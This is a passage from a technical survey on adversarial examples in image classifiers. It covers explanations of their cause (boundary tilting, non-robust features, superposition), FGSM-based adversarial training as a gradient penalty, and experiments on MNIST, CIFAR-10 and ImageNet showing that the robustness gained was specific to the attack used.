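Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the most detailed criticism of the argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accepted that the shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, n, but pointed out that the score w·x grows too. If weights and pixels keep the same distribution as n increases, the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant, and the classifier becomes no easier to fool.

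They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, adding a little noise, and training a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have about 50 times as many pixels.

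Enlarging an image by interpolation adds pixels that largely repeat their neighbours, so the evidence for the correct label grows along with the change an attack can make to the score. Inputs that carry little information about the label could add to ‖w‖₁ without adding as much to the score. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that more dimensions always mean more vulnerability, but not the weaker claim that they often do. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) supports the weaker claim. On image datasets designed to isolate the effect of resolution, adversarial examples became consistently easier to make as resolution rose. In one dataset, the mean squared perturbation for an untargeted attack fell by a factor of about 15 between the lowest resolution, 64, and the highest, 400. The study does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional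 geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. The right half has 5,000 pixels, so a perturbation of size ε can shift the score by about 5,000ε. But the scores of the two classes also differ by 5,000, so reaching the boundary halfway between them takes ε = 0.5. At that size the right half is grey, and a person would also place the image between the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues had written both that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples and that linear behaviour in high dimensions is *sufficient* for them. The example refutes the second statement, taken literally.

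Their own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting a classifier's boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary changes almost none of the classifier's answers on real images, but can bring the boundary very close to them. In one calculation, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its earlier value.

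Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier and the one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. On the 3s and 7s, this angle rose from 5% of a right angle with the strongest regularization to 92% with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularization. In the weakly regularized classifiers, the perturbations were faint and looked like noise, as they do for GoogLeNet. With more regularization, they were visible and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Tanay and Griffin concluded that strong adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, at least in linear classifiers.

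For deep networks this was only a hypothesis, and they said they didn't know how to regularize such networks effectively. Ordinary weight penalties could fail even in the linear case. After standard preprocessing that rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, a regularized SVM had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance.

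Overfitting does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues had already asked why several models with excess capacity would all mislabel unusual points in the same way if each had merely overfitted its own training data.

### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that datasets contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label, and that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them.

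They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, and use two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average doesn't become negative after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. Features that pass only the first test are useful but non-robust.

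In the main experiment, the researchers picked a random new label for each CIFAR-10 training image and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then stored the image with the new label, so a picture that a person would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images got 63.3% of the ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still reached 43.7%.

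If adversarial perturbations came only from one network's overfitting, training another network on them shouldn't teach it anything about real images. Ilyas and colleagues made this argument against the boundary tilting explanation. They also objected to the linearity explanation, arguing that some adversarial examples violate the classifier's local linearity and that less linear classifiers are not more robust, but they accepted that the success of FGSM gives it some support.

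The accounts are less opposed than their authors' wording suggests. Take a linear feature f(x) = w·x plus a constant. The worst max-norm perturbation lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖₁, so a useful feature is non-robust exactly when

average of y·f(x) < ε‖w‖₁

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the average strength of the evidence for the correct label, and Tanay and Griffin said that the right-hand side must be compared with it. Ilyas and colleagues added that real data contain many features for which the inequality holds, and that these features generalize to new images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggested that some of these features respond to small parts of things people do recognize, such as a dog's nose.

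Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example either. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which another network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. Training on ordinary adversarial examples with random new labels gave 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while training on examples built not to transfer gave 11.3%, close to chance.

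They then estimated how common each kind is. For every successful attack on a network, they checked whether the perturbation also changed the output of four other networks that differed only in their random starting point. They called the example an adversarial bug if the other networks' output hardly changed. With perturbations limited to 3/255, 39.6% of the successful examples changed that output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did. The bugs lay where the loss curves sharply, which is hard to reconcile with a purely linear account. About 86% of them reverted to the original label after ordinary augmentations such as flips and crops.

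In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote that there is still no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples and proposed that superposition may be a major or even the primary cause. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and changing one disturbs others. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition in small artificial models and in ResNet18, an image network.

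Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, linked this to non-robust features. He trained a small model to reproduce 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, through 20 dimensions. With adversarial training, the model dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The clean split is not very surprising, since the strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones. Elimadi did not test the explanation on real images.

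## 2014: the mixed clean and adversarial objective as a regularizer

Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method into the training loss itself. For an input x with label y, they minimized a weighted sum of the loss on the clean input and the loss on its FGSM version:

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε·sign(∂L/∂x), y)

The weight α ranges from 0, where the network trains on adversarial examples alone, to 1, which is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5 in every experiment. It was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't look for a better value.

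In data augmentation terms, each clean image gets one altered copy with the same label and the same weight in the loss. The algorithm uses the copy for one training step and makes a new one the next time the image comes up.

### One training step

A step of this training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, run the network on them and compute the clean loss.
2. Run the backward pass, which gives both the parameter gradient ∂L/∂θ and the input gradient ∂L/∂x.
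3. Add ε to every pixel whose gradient is positive and subtract ε from every pixel whose gradient is negative.
4. Run the network on the altered images with the original labels, and compute a second parameter gradient, treating the perturbation as a constant.
5. Add the two parameter gradients with weights α and 1 − α, and move the parameters a small step against the sum.

Treating the perturbation as a constant needs some justification, because it depends on the parameters. A network with different weights has a different input gradient, and so a different perturbation δ. By the chain rule, the full derivative of the adversarial loss is

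∂L/∂θ + Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)(∂δᵢ/∂θ)

with the derivatives of L taken at x + δ. But δᵢ is ε times a sign, and the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero or undefined, and the second term contributes nothing that gradient descent could use.

The drawback, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, is that the update can't account for the adversary's reaction. A step that lowers the loss on the current perturbation may flip some signs in the input gradient, and the new perturbation may then do as much damage as the old one. They also tried attacks with a useful derivative, which rotated the image slightly towards the gradient or added a multiple of the gradient. Training on the resulting examples regularized the network much less, perhaps, they suggested, because such examples are easier to classify.

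### A penalty on the steepness of the loss

For small ε, FGSM raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient ∂L/∂x. The mixed objective is then approximately

αL + (1 − α)(L + ε‖g‖₁) = L + (1 − α)ε‖g‖₁

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its steepness at the training image. In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived a family of such penalties, one for each way of measuring the size of a perturbation, with FGSM as the max-norm case. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) gave the result for α = 0.5, where the penalty's coefficient is ε/2.

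Gradient penalties are older than adversarial examples. In 1991, Drucker and LeCun proposed double backpropagation, which penalizes the L2 norm of the same gradient, in the hope that a less sensitive network would generalize better. Training with this penalty is difficult because it requires differentiating the gradient again, with respect to the weights. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), earlier researchers who wanted such a penalty had trouble computing that derivative and used approximations instead.

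The FGSM step gets around the problem. To first order, the parameter gradient at the altered image is

∂L/∂θ + Σᵢ δᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂θ

with both derivatives taken at the clean image. Since δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), the sum is exactly the derivative of ε‖g‖₁ with respect to θ. The second run of the network thus supplies the effect of the second derivatives without anyone computing them.

Bishop's penalty for random noise is proportional to the variance of the noise, so halving the noise divides the penalty by four, whereas halving ε only halves the adversarial penalty. The adversarial penalty is therefore much stronger for small perturbations. It also applies to the slope of the loss, whereas Bishop's applies to the slope of the output. With cross-entropy, the input gradient contains the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer as a factor, so the adversarial penalty shrinks on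 images that the network classifies correctly and confidently. Lyu and colleagues saw this as an advantage over weight decay, which penalizes the weights regardless of how well the network is doing.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation on CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks of the same design at a range of strengths, some with a gradient penalty and others on equal parts clean and adversarial images. The two methods produced nearly identical curves of gradient size, vulnerability to attack and clean accuracy against strength. The choice of norm hardly mattered once they rescaled ε. Lyu and colleagues had worried that the L1 penalty was unnatural because it doesn't treat all directions in the input space alike.

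This is good evidence for small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured vulnerability with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, a fiftieth of the ε that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. The 2018 paper acknowledges that for larger changes, the terms the approximation drops may outweigh the one it keeps.

Another weakness is that the penalty measures the slope only at each training image, so the loss can be flat there and steep a short distance away. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats an earlier objection that limiting a model's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains it only very near the training examples. Small gradients at the training images also need not carry over to new images. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test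 images.

The mixed objective accounts for the loss slightly farther from the original image than the penalty does, because it evaluates the loss at the altered image, where every pixel has changed by ε. It still uses only two points per image, the original and one corner of the box of allowed perturbations.

### Logistic regression and L1 weight decay

In logistic regression the adversarial loss has an exact formula, which makes the differences from ordinary penalties easy to see. Write ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)), so that the clean loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)) for labels y = ±1. The worst perturbation, −yε·sign(w), lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. The adversarial loss is therefore

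ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Goodfellow and colleagues printed it as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which agrees with this only for y = 1. For y = −1 the printed formula becomes ζ(w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁), so a larger ε would reduce the loss on every image of that class. The error seems to come from their remark that the sign of the gradient is −sign(w), which is true only for y = 1.

Later papers include the label. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) replaces x with x − εy·sign(w), and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) defines the loss as the maximum of log(1 + exp(−y(x + δ)·w)) over the allowed perturbations. *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization* (2018) derives an equivalent form, where the sign of the classifier's error on each example determines the direction of the shift.

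The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, but here the term is inside ζ. For example, with w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), b = 0, y = 1 and ε = 0.25, the score w·x is 1.2 and ‖w‖₁ is 3.5, so the attack can lower the score by 0.875, to 0.325. The table gives the resulting losses for these weights and for weights ten times as large. Its third column is the gradient-penalty approximation to the adversarial loss, L + ε‖g‖₁.

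| Weights | Clean loss | Approximate adversarial loss | Exact adversarial loss | L1 term ε‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.263 | 0.466 | 0.544 | 0.875 |
| 10w | 0.000006 | 0.00006 | 0.038 | 8.75 |

Multiplying the weights by ten changes the model's confidence but none of its classifications. The L1 term grows tenfold, while the adversarial loss almost disappears because even the perturbed image now has a score of 3.25 on the correct side. Goodfellow and colleagues described L1 weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training because it keeps penalizing the weights even when the margin is already good.

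The bottom row also shows that the gradient penalty can fail badly. The loss is so flat at the clean image that the approximation gives 0.00006, about 600 times too low. The penalty doesn't account for the steeper slope further out because it uses only the gradient at the clean image.

The adversarial term fades only when the margin is large enough. With x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) the score is 0.8, and the attack can push it past zero. The adversarial loss is then 0.731 with the original weights and 1.137 with the larger ones, so extra confidence increases the loss. To drive the loss to zero on a whole dataset, the classifier needs y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖₁ for every example. Geometrically, a flat boundary has to separate the full boxes of allowed perturbations around the images. If no boundary can, adversarial training will worsen the underfitting, as Goodfellow and colleagues warned.

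The fading also depends on the loss function. With the squared loss of linear regression, the worst case for one example is

(|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖₁)²

and ε²‖w‖₁² remains even when the model fits the example perfectly. Here the resemblance to weight decay is much closer. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) compared max-norm adversarial training with Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Both set many weights to exactly zero, and the weights changed in extremely similar ways as the strength of the regularization increased.

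With more than two labels, L1 weight decay overestimates the damage from adversarial perturbations even more. It penalizes the weights for each label's score as if an adversary could choose a separate worst-case perturbation for each score. But all the scores share the same perturbed input, and usually no single perturbation aligns with all their weight vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the overestimate to be larger still in deep networks.

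They had some experimental support for this. Adversarial training of maxout networks on MNIST worked well with ε = 0.25. When they put L1 weight decay on the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than that ε, was too large, and the network got stuck with more than 5% error on the *training* set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but had no regularization benefit. They gave no test errors for these weight decay runs.

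### Clean error on MNIST

The main experiment started from an earlier result on permutation-invariant MNIST. In *Maxout Networks*, Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) had trained a network with two maxout layers, using dropout and a cap on the length of each weight vector. They chose the settings on 10,000 held-out training images, then continued training on all 60,000. The network's test error was 0.94%, the best they knew of without unsupervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from the images without their labels.

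Adding the adversarial half of the loss reduced the error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. That difference is about the size of the sampling error in either figure, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%.

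The second change was to the criterion for stopping training. The 2013 network trained until its error on the held-out images had not fallen for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. With adversarial training, the clean validation error levelled off while the validation error on adversarial examples still changed. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the adversarial validation error to choose the number of epochs, then retrained on all 60,000 images. The choice of criterion can matter because clean and adversarial error need not move together. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found that, in ordinary training on other image data, continuing after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve clean accuracy while severely damaging robustness.

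They trained the final network five times with different random seeds. Four runs had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout, 240 units per layer | no | 0.94% |
| Maxout, 240 units per layer | yes | 0.84% |
| Maxout, 1,600 units per layer | no | 1.14% |
| Maxout, 1,600 units per layer | yes | 0.782% (average of five runs) |
| Deep Boltzmann machine with dropout | no | 0.79% |

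The average of 0.782% was the best published result on this version of MNIST, but Goodfellow and colleagues called it statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% in the last row, which differs by less than one test image. Other researchers had obtained the 0.79% by training a generative model of the images and then fine-tuning it as a classifier with dropout.

The measured benefit of adversarial training depends on which networks are compared. The large network trained without it had an error of 1.14%, and the one trained with it had an error of 0.782%, or about 36 fewer misclassified images. If the two networks' mistakes were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 14 images, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the stopping rule may also have differed between the two networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported only one figure for the network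 without adversarial training.

Someone who wants the best classifier would compare the best network of each kind, with error rates of 0.94% and 0.782%. The gap is about 16 test images, little more than one standard error. Averaging five runs does little to reduce this uncertainty because all five use the same test images, but it does show that the result wasn't due to a lucky seed.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial training regularized a network too large for its data, beyond what dropout had achieved, but weaker evidence that the method beat a well-chosen smaller network. All of this evidence comes from one small dataset of digits. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa later called the improvement on ordinary test data marginal. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter asked whether adversarial training was an "ultimate" form of data augmentation, then showed a case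 where it consistently lowered clean accuracy.

### Adversarial error and the controls

This paper measured how well the trained network resisted attack, which the 2013 paper had not done. Adversarial training reduced the error on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%.

To test whether any perturbation of that size would work, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two more maxout networks on images with random noise. For one network they added either ε or −ε at random to each pixel, and for the other a random value between −ε and ε.

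| Training | Error under FGSM | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±ε in each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The ±ε noise is the more informative control because it matches the FGSM perturbations in both max norm and L2 norm. Both methods move each image to a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, and they differ only in how they choose the signs. With 784 pixels, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and training on random ones gave almost no protection against the one FGSM chooses.

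The controls are less well documented for clean error. Goodfellow and colleagues stated in their summary that neither noise nor L1 weight decay reproduced the regularizing effect, but they reported no clean error rates for the noise-trained networks.

Another experiment, in the appendix, used "rubbish" inputs, which belong to no class. An ordinary maxout network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of images made of Gaussian noise. Training could reduce this error to zero, but it neither harmed nor significantly improved the classification of real digits. Correcting a network's behaviour on strange inputs is evidently not enough to regularize it.

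Adversarial examples computed on the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples computed on the trained network itself fooled it 17.9% of the time. This is odd because the second attack is white-box, so it uses strictly more information and should normally do more damage. In the other direction, examples computed on the trained network fooled the original one 40.9% of the time.

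Confidence on mistakes fell from 97.6% to 81.4%, which is still far too high to serve as a warning. The first-layer weights also changed visibly, and Goodfellow and colleagues described them as more localized and easier to interpret.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" claimed only that the network had become "somewhat resistant". Training and testing both used FGSM at the same ε. The 17.9% error rate is therefore a lower bound on the error under the worst allowed perturbations, and the experiment does not show how much higher the true figure is.

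### Worst cases, noisy inputs and copied labels

Goodfellow and colleagues interpreted this training in several ways. One interpretation is a game in which the adversary perturbs the data and the network learns to minimize the worst-case error. Another is a form of active learning, in which a model selects new points for labeling. Here the new points are the perturbed images, and a simple rule replaces the human labeler, copying each label from the nearest training image. The copied label is right as long as ε is small enough for a person to see the same digit.

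"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also compared the method to hard-example mining, as the 2013 paper had. In its version of the comparison, the hard examples are picked from noisy copies of each image.

The last interpretation is a mathematical claim, that the training minimizes an upper bound on the expected loss under noise drawn uniformly from the box. It starts from a simple fact. No point in the box has a higher loss than the worst one, so the average over the box can't either:

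average of L(θ, x + ξ, y) ≤ max L(θ, x + δ, y)

for noise ξ within the limit ε. But FGSM doesn't compute the right-hand side. It computes the loss at one particular point, which also lies at or below the maximum:

L(θ, x + ε·sign(∂L/∂x), y) ≤ max L(θ, x + δ, y)

If two quantities have the same upper bound, either can be the larger. The claim is therefore certain only if FGSM finds the true maximum, which makes the second line an equality.

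A single input value is enough for a counterexample. Suppose the loss at x + tε is 2 + t/2 − t², for t between −1 and 1. The loss slopes upward at t = 0, so FGSM moves to t = 1, where the loss is 1.5. The average over the interval is about 1.67, and the maximum, at t = 1/4, is about 2.06. The FGSM loss is lower than both the average under noise and the clean loss of 2, because the step goes past the peak and down the other side.

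FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so the bound holds there. It also holds wherever the loss is linear across the box, because the noise then averages out and leaves the clean loss. The 2014 experiments didn't test how often it holds for a maxout network at ε = 0.25.

Even with an exact attack, the bound would hold only for the adversarial half of the objective. The other half is the clean loss, which may be far below the average loss over the box if the network fits the training image well but nearby points badly. The mixed objective can then fall below that average too.

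The game interpretation has the same weakness as the bound, because both require the worst perturbation. Hard-example mining and active learning require only examples that are correctly labelled and hard for the current network, and regularization may not require more than that.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

In the 2013 experiments, Szegedy and colleagues saw improvements only when they made adversarial examples for the output of every layer. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input alone was usually better for maxout networks, which gave their best results.

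Their explanation was that training can weaken the effect of a fixed-size perturbation by making the hidden values large. Multiplying the weights and biases going into a layer of rectified linear units by ten, and dividing the weights coming out of it by ten, leaves the network's output for every image unchanged. A perturbation of size ε in the hidden layer then has only a tenth of the effect, even though the network has learned nothing useful about the images. Maxout units can be rescaled in the same way, but the input can't, because its pixels stay between 0 and 1.

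Sigmoid units, which Szegedy and colleagues had used, can't grow in this way because their output stays between 0 and 1. That fits the difference between the two papers, as does another 2014 experiment with a saturating model, whose units level off for large inputs. In that experiment, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input, but not better.

The difference between the attacks may also have contributed. The L-BFGS search had no ε and used whatever distance was enough to change the label. If the hidden values had grown tenfold, the perturbations would have grown with them.

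A network can weaken a perturbation added to its hidden values by making those values larger. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the vector of hidden values through a small angle instead, since the change a rotation makes grows in proportion to the values. They could train maxout networks this way, but the regularizing effect was much weaker than that of ordinary input perturbations.

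Perturbing the last hidden layer worked worst and led to underfitting. Goodfellow et al. attributed this to the limits of what the layers above the perturbation can represent. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with at least one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function as closely as desired, including one that stays constant around each training image, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The last hidden layer is followed only by a linear map and a softmax, which can't stay constant around every training point and still give different points different labels. Goodfellow et al. think adversarial training is clearly useful only when the model has the capacity to learn to resist adversarial examples.

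In a later experiment by Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, perturbing the hidden layers again worked better than perturbing the input. They trained a small network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with weight decay but no dropout. The network had two hidden layers of tanh units, which have a bounded output, as sigmoids do. Its clean accuracy was 39.5% with ordinary training, 40.5% with FGSM on the input and 43.3% with their own perturbations of the hidden layers.

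Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa also measured how strongly each trained network responded to small input changes in different directions. FGSM training had damped the response in every direction, including those in which the ordinary network was most sensitive. The hidden-layer perturbations had mainly damped it in directions where the ordinary network was less sensitive. They thought this explained why FGSM training gave slightly more robustness and less accuracy, because it also suppressed variation that the network needed to tell the classes apart.

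## 2015 and 2016: signs that the robustness was specific to the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM both to train their MNIST network and to test it. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani and colleagues (2016) argued that such tests, typical of early work on defences, can't establish that a network has become robust. If a network trains on adversarial examples found by one algorithm, and that algorithm then finds fewer of them, the network may have overfitted to the algorithm. A different algorithm might still find as many as before.

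### A search within one linear region

To check for this, Bastani and colleagues built a new search algorithm for networks of rectified linear units. As long as no unit switches between returning its input and returning zero, the whole network is a linear function of the image. The images around x that leave every unit in the state it has at x form a region with flat sides, and within that region the nearest image with a wrong label l is the solution of this problem:

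minimize ‖x′ − x‖∞ subject to: every unit has the same state at x′ as at x, and no label scores higher than l at x′

All the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. To save time, Bastani and colleagues searched only for adversarial examples that would be given the label with the second-highest score at x. They also started the solver with a few of the conditions and added others only when a solution violated them. This cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

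The closest adversarial example may lie outside the region or have another label, so the distances are only upper limits, as with L-BFGS.

Bastani and colleagues summarized the distances with two measures, both using a limit ε. *Adversarial frequency* is the share of test images for which the network's label changes within distance ε, which corresponds to adversarial error under the worst allowed perturbations. *Adversarial severity* is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example among those images, so a lower number is worse. They set ε to 20 of the 255 steps between black and white, or about 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale.

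### Overfitting to L-BFGS

The baseline in their main experiment was the box-constrained L-BFGS search of 2013, run with Tabacof and Valle's software. They also tried FGSM but left it out because, with steps of size 20, it found only one adversarial example among the 10,000 MNIST test images. On the same network, the linear program found adversarial examples within a distance of 20 for about 715 images.

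Bastani and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network. They computed an adversarial example for every training image, added these to the training set and continued training at a lower learning rate. They repeated this process once. They trained one copy of the network on L-BFGS examples and another on examples from the linear program.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by linear program |
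|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS examples, two rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Linear-program examples, two rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Training on L-BFGS examples reduced the number of images on which the network was vulnerable by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by about 18 out of 715 when measured with the linear program. Training on the linear program's examples lowered the frequency of vulnerable images by 30% when measured with the linear program and by 15% when measured with L-BFGS.

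Two problems complicate the comparison between the two kinds of training. Bastani and colleagues required the wrong label to win by a margin so that the examples would survive rounding to whole pixel values. This margin was 3.0 for the linear program's training examples but only 0.15 for L-BFGS, which found far fewer examples when the margin was larger. The two training sets therefore differed in how firmly the network misclassified them, as well as in the search algorithm. The largest improvement in the table also comes from testing a network with the same algorithm that generated its training examples, which is the practice the experiment was meant to expose. But neither problem affects the result for L-BFGS training, where a gain of a quarter almost vanished when the network was tested with a better search algorithm.

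On CIFAR-10, training a much deeper network on the linear program's examples reduced its adversarial frequency only from 61.5% to 59.6%, even when measured with the same linear program.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already warned that imprecise attacks can lead to misleading conclusions about robustness. For a linear classifier with two labels and score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

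r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

DeepFool applies this formula to a linear approximation of the network, moves the image, makes a new approximation there, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, it needed an average perturbation of 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM.

Part of this 25-fold gap comes from how Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the comparison. FGSM is designed for the max norm and changes every pixel by the same amount, which makes its perturbations larger than necessary under the L2 norm. They also used a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so easily fooled images received much larger perturbations than they needed. Even so, a single gradient step clearly gave a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

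### Adversarial training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported the clearest sign that training on single-step examples gave only narrow protection. They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet, using 50 machines for about 150,000 steps.

Each machine processed 32 images at a time. It replaced 16 of them with adversarial versions computed for the current network and left the other 16 clean. The loss was

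[ Σ L(clean images) + λ Σ L(adversarial images) ] / (16 + 16λ)

with λ = 0.3. The adversarial half thus had about 23% of the total weight, compared with 50% in the 2014 objective. Another difference from 2014 is that an image appeared in a batch as either a clean or an adversarial version, never both. Inception v3 uses batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network by their mean and spread over the batch, and Kurakin and colleagues found it important for each batch to contain both kinds of image.

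They also drew a new ε for every adversarial example, between 0 and 16 on the 255-step scale, with small values more likely than large ones. When they kept ε fixed, the network became robust only to that value. This robustness was even narrower than the kind Bastani and colleagues had found.

To make the adversarial examples, they used a variant of FGSM. Instead of raising the loss for the correct label, it lowers the loss for the label that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

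x_adv = x − ε·sign(∂L(θ, x, y_LL)/∂x)

The iterative version takes steps of size 1 and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. For ε = 16 it takes 20 steps. The "basic iterative" attack works the same way but uses ordinary FGSM steps, which move the image away from the correct label. The table gives top-1 accuracy at ε = 16, meaning the share of images for which the network's most probable label is correct.

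| Attack | Gradients per image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, least likely label | 1 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 20 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 20 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network was almost as accurate under the single-step attack as on clean images, where the training had lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Under an attack that took 20 smaller steps towards the least likely label, its accuracy fell to 1.5%. Under the basic iterative attack, it was slightly less accurate than a network with no adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues reported that single-step adversarial training gave no robustness to iterative attacks.

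However, training on any of the single-step attacks tested improved accuracy under all the others, by varying amounts, so the network had not simply memorized one formula. Each of these attacks uses only the gradient at the clean image.

Under the single-step attack, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 27.2% at ε = 4 and 29.5% at ε = 16. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 4 is also allowed at ε = 16, so accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations can't rise with ε. The larger step must therefore have missed damaging perturbations closer to the image, which means single-step accuracy can overstate robustness.

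Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on examples from iterative attacks. This took much more computation, lowered clean accuracy significantly and did not make the network robust. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. With single-step training, widening the network helped against single-step attacks. A network of twice the normal width was nearly as accurate on single-step adversarial images as on clean ones, but no network came close to this under iterative attacks.

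Replacing the rectified linear units gave mixed results. The most strongly nonlinear replacement, whose output falls back towards zero for large inputs, raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely-label attack from 8.0% to 25.8% at ε = 4. At ε = 16, accuracy was only 2.4%, and the replacement lowered clean accuracy by about two points. These results give limited support to the 2014 suggestion that less linear networks would be harder to fool.

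### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used ordinary FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified adversarial images more accurately than clean ones. Top-1 accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% on adversarial images at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8. When they used the least-likely-label attack instead, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72% and 73.4% on adversarial ones.

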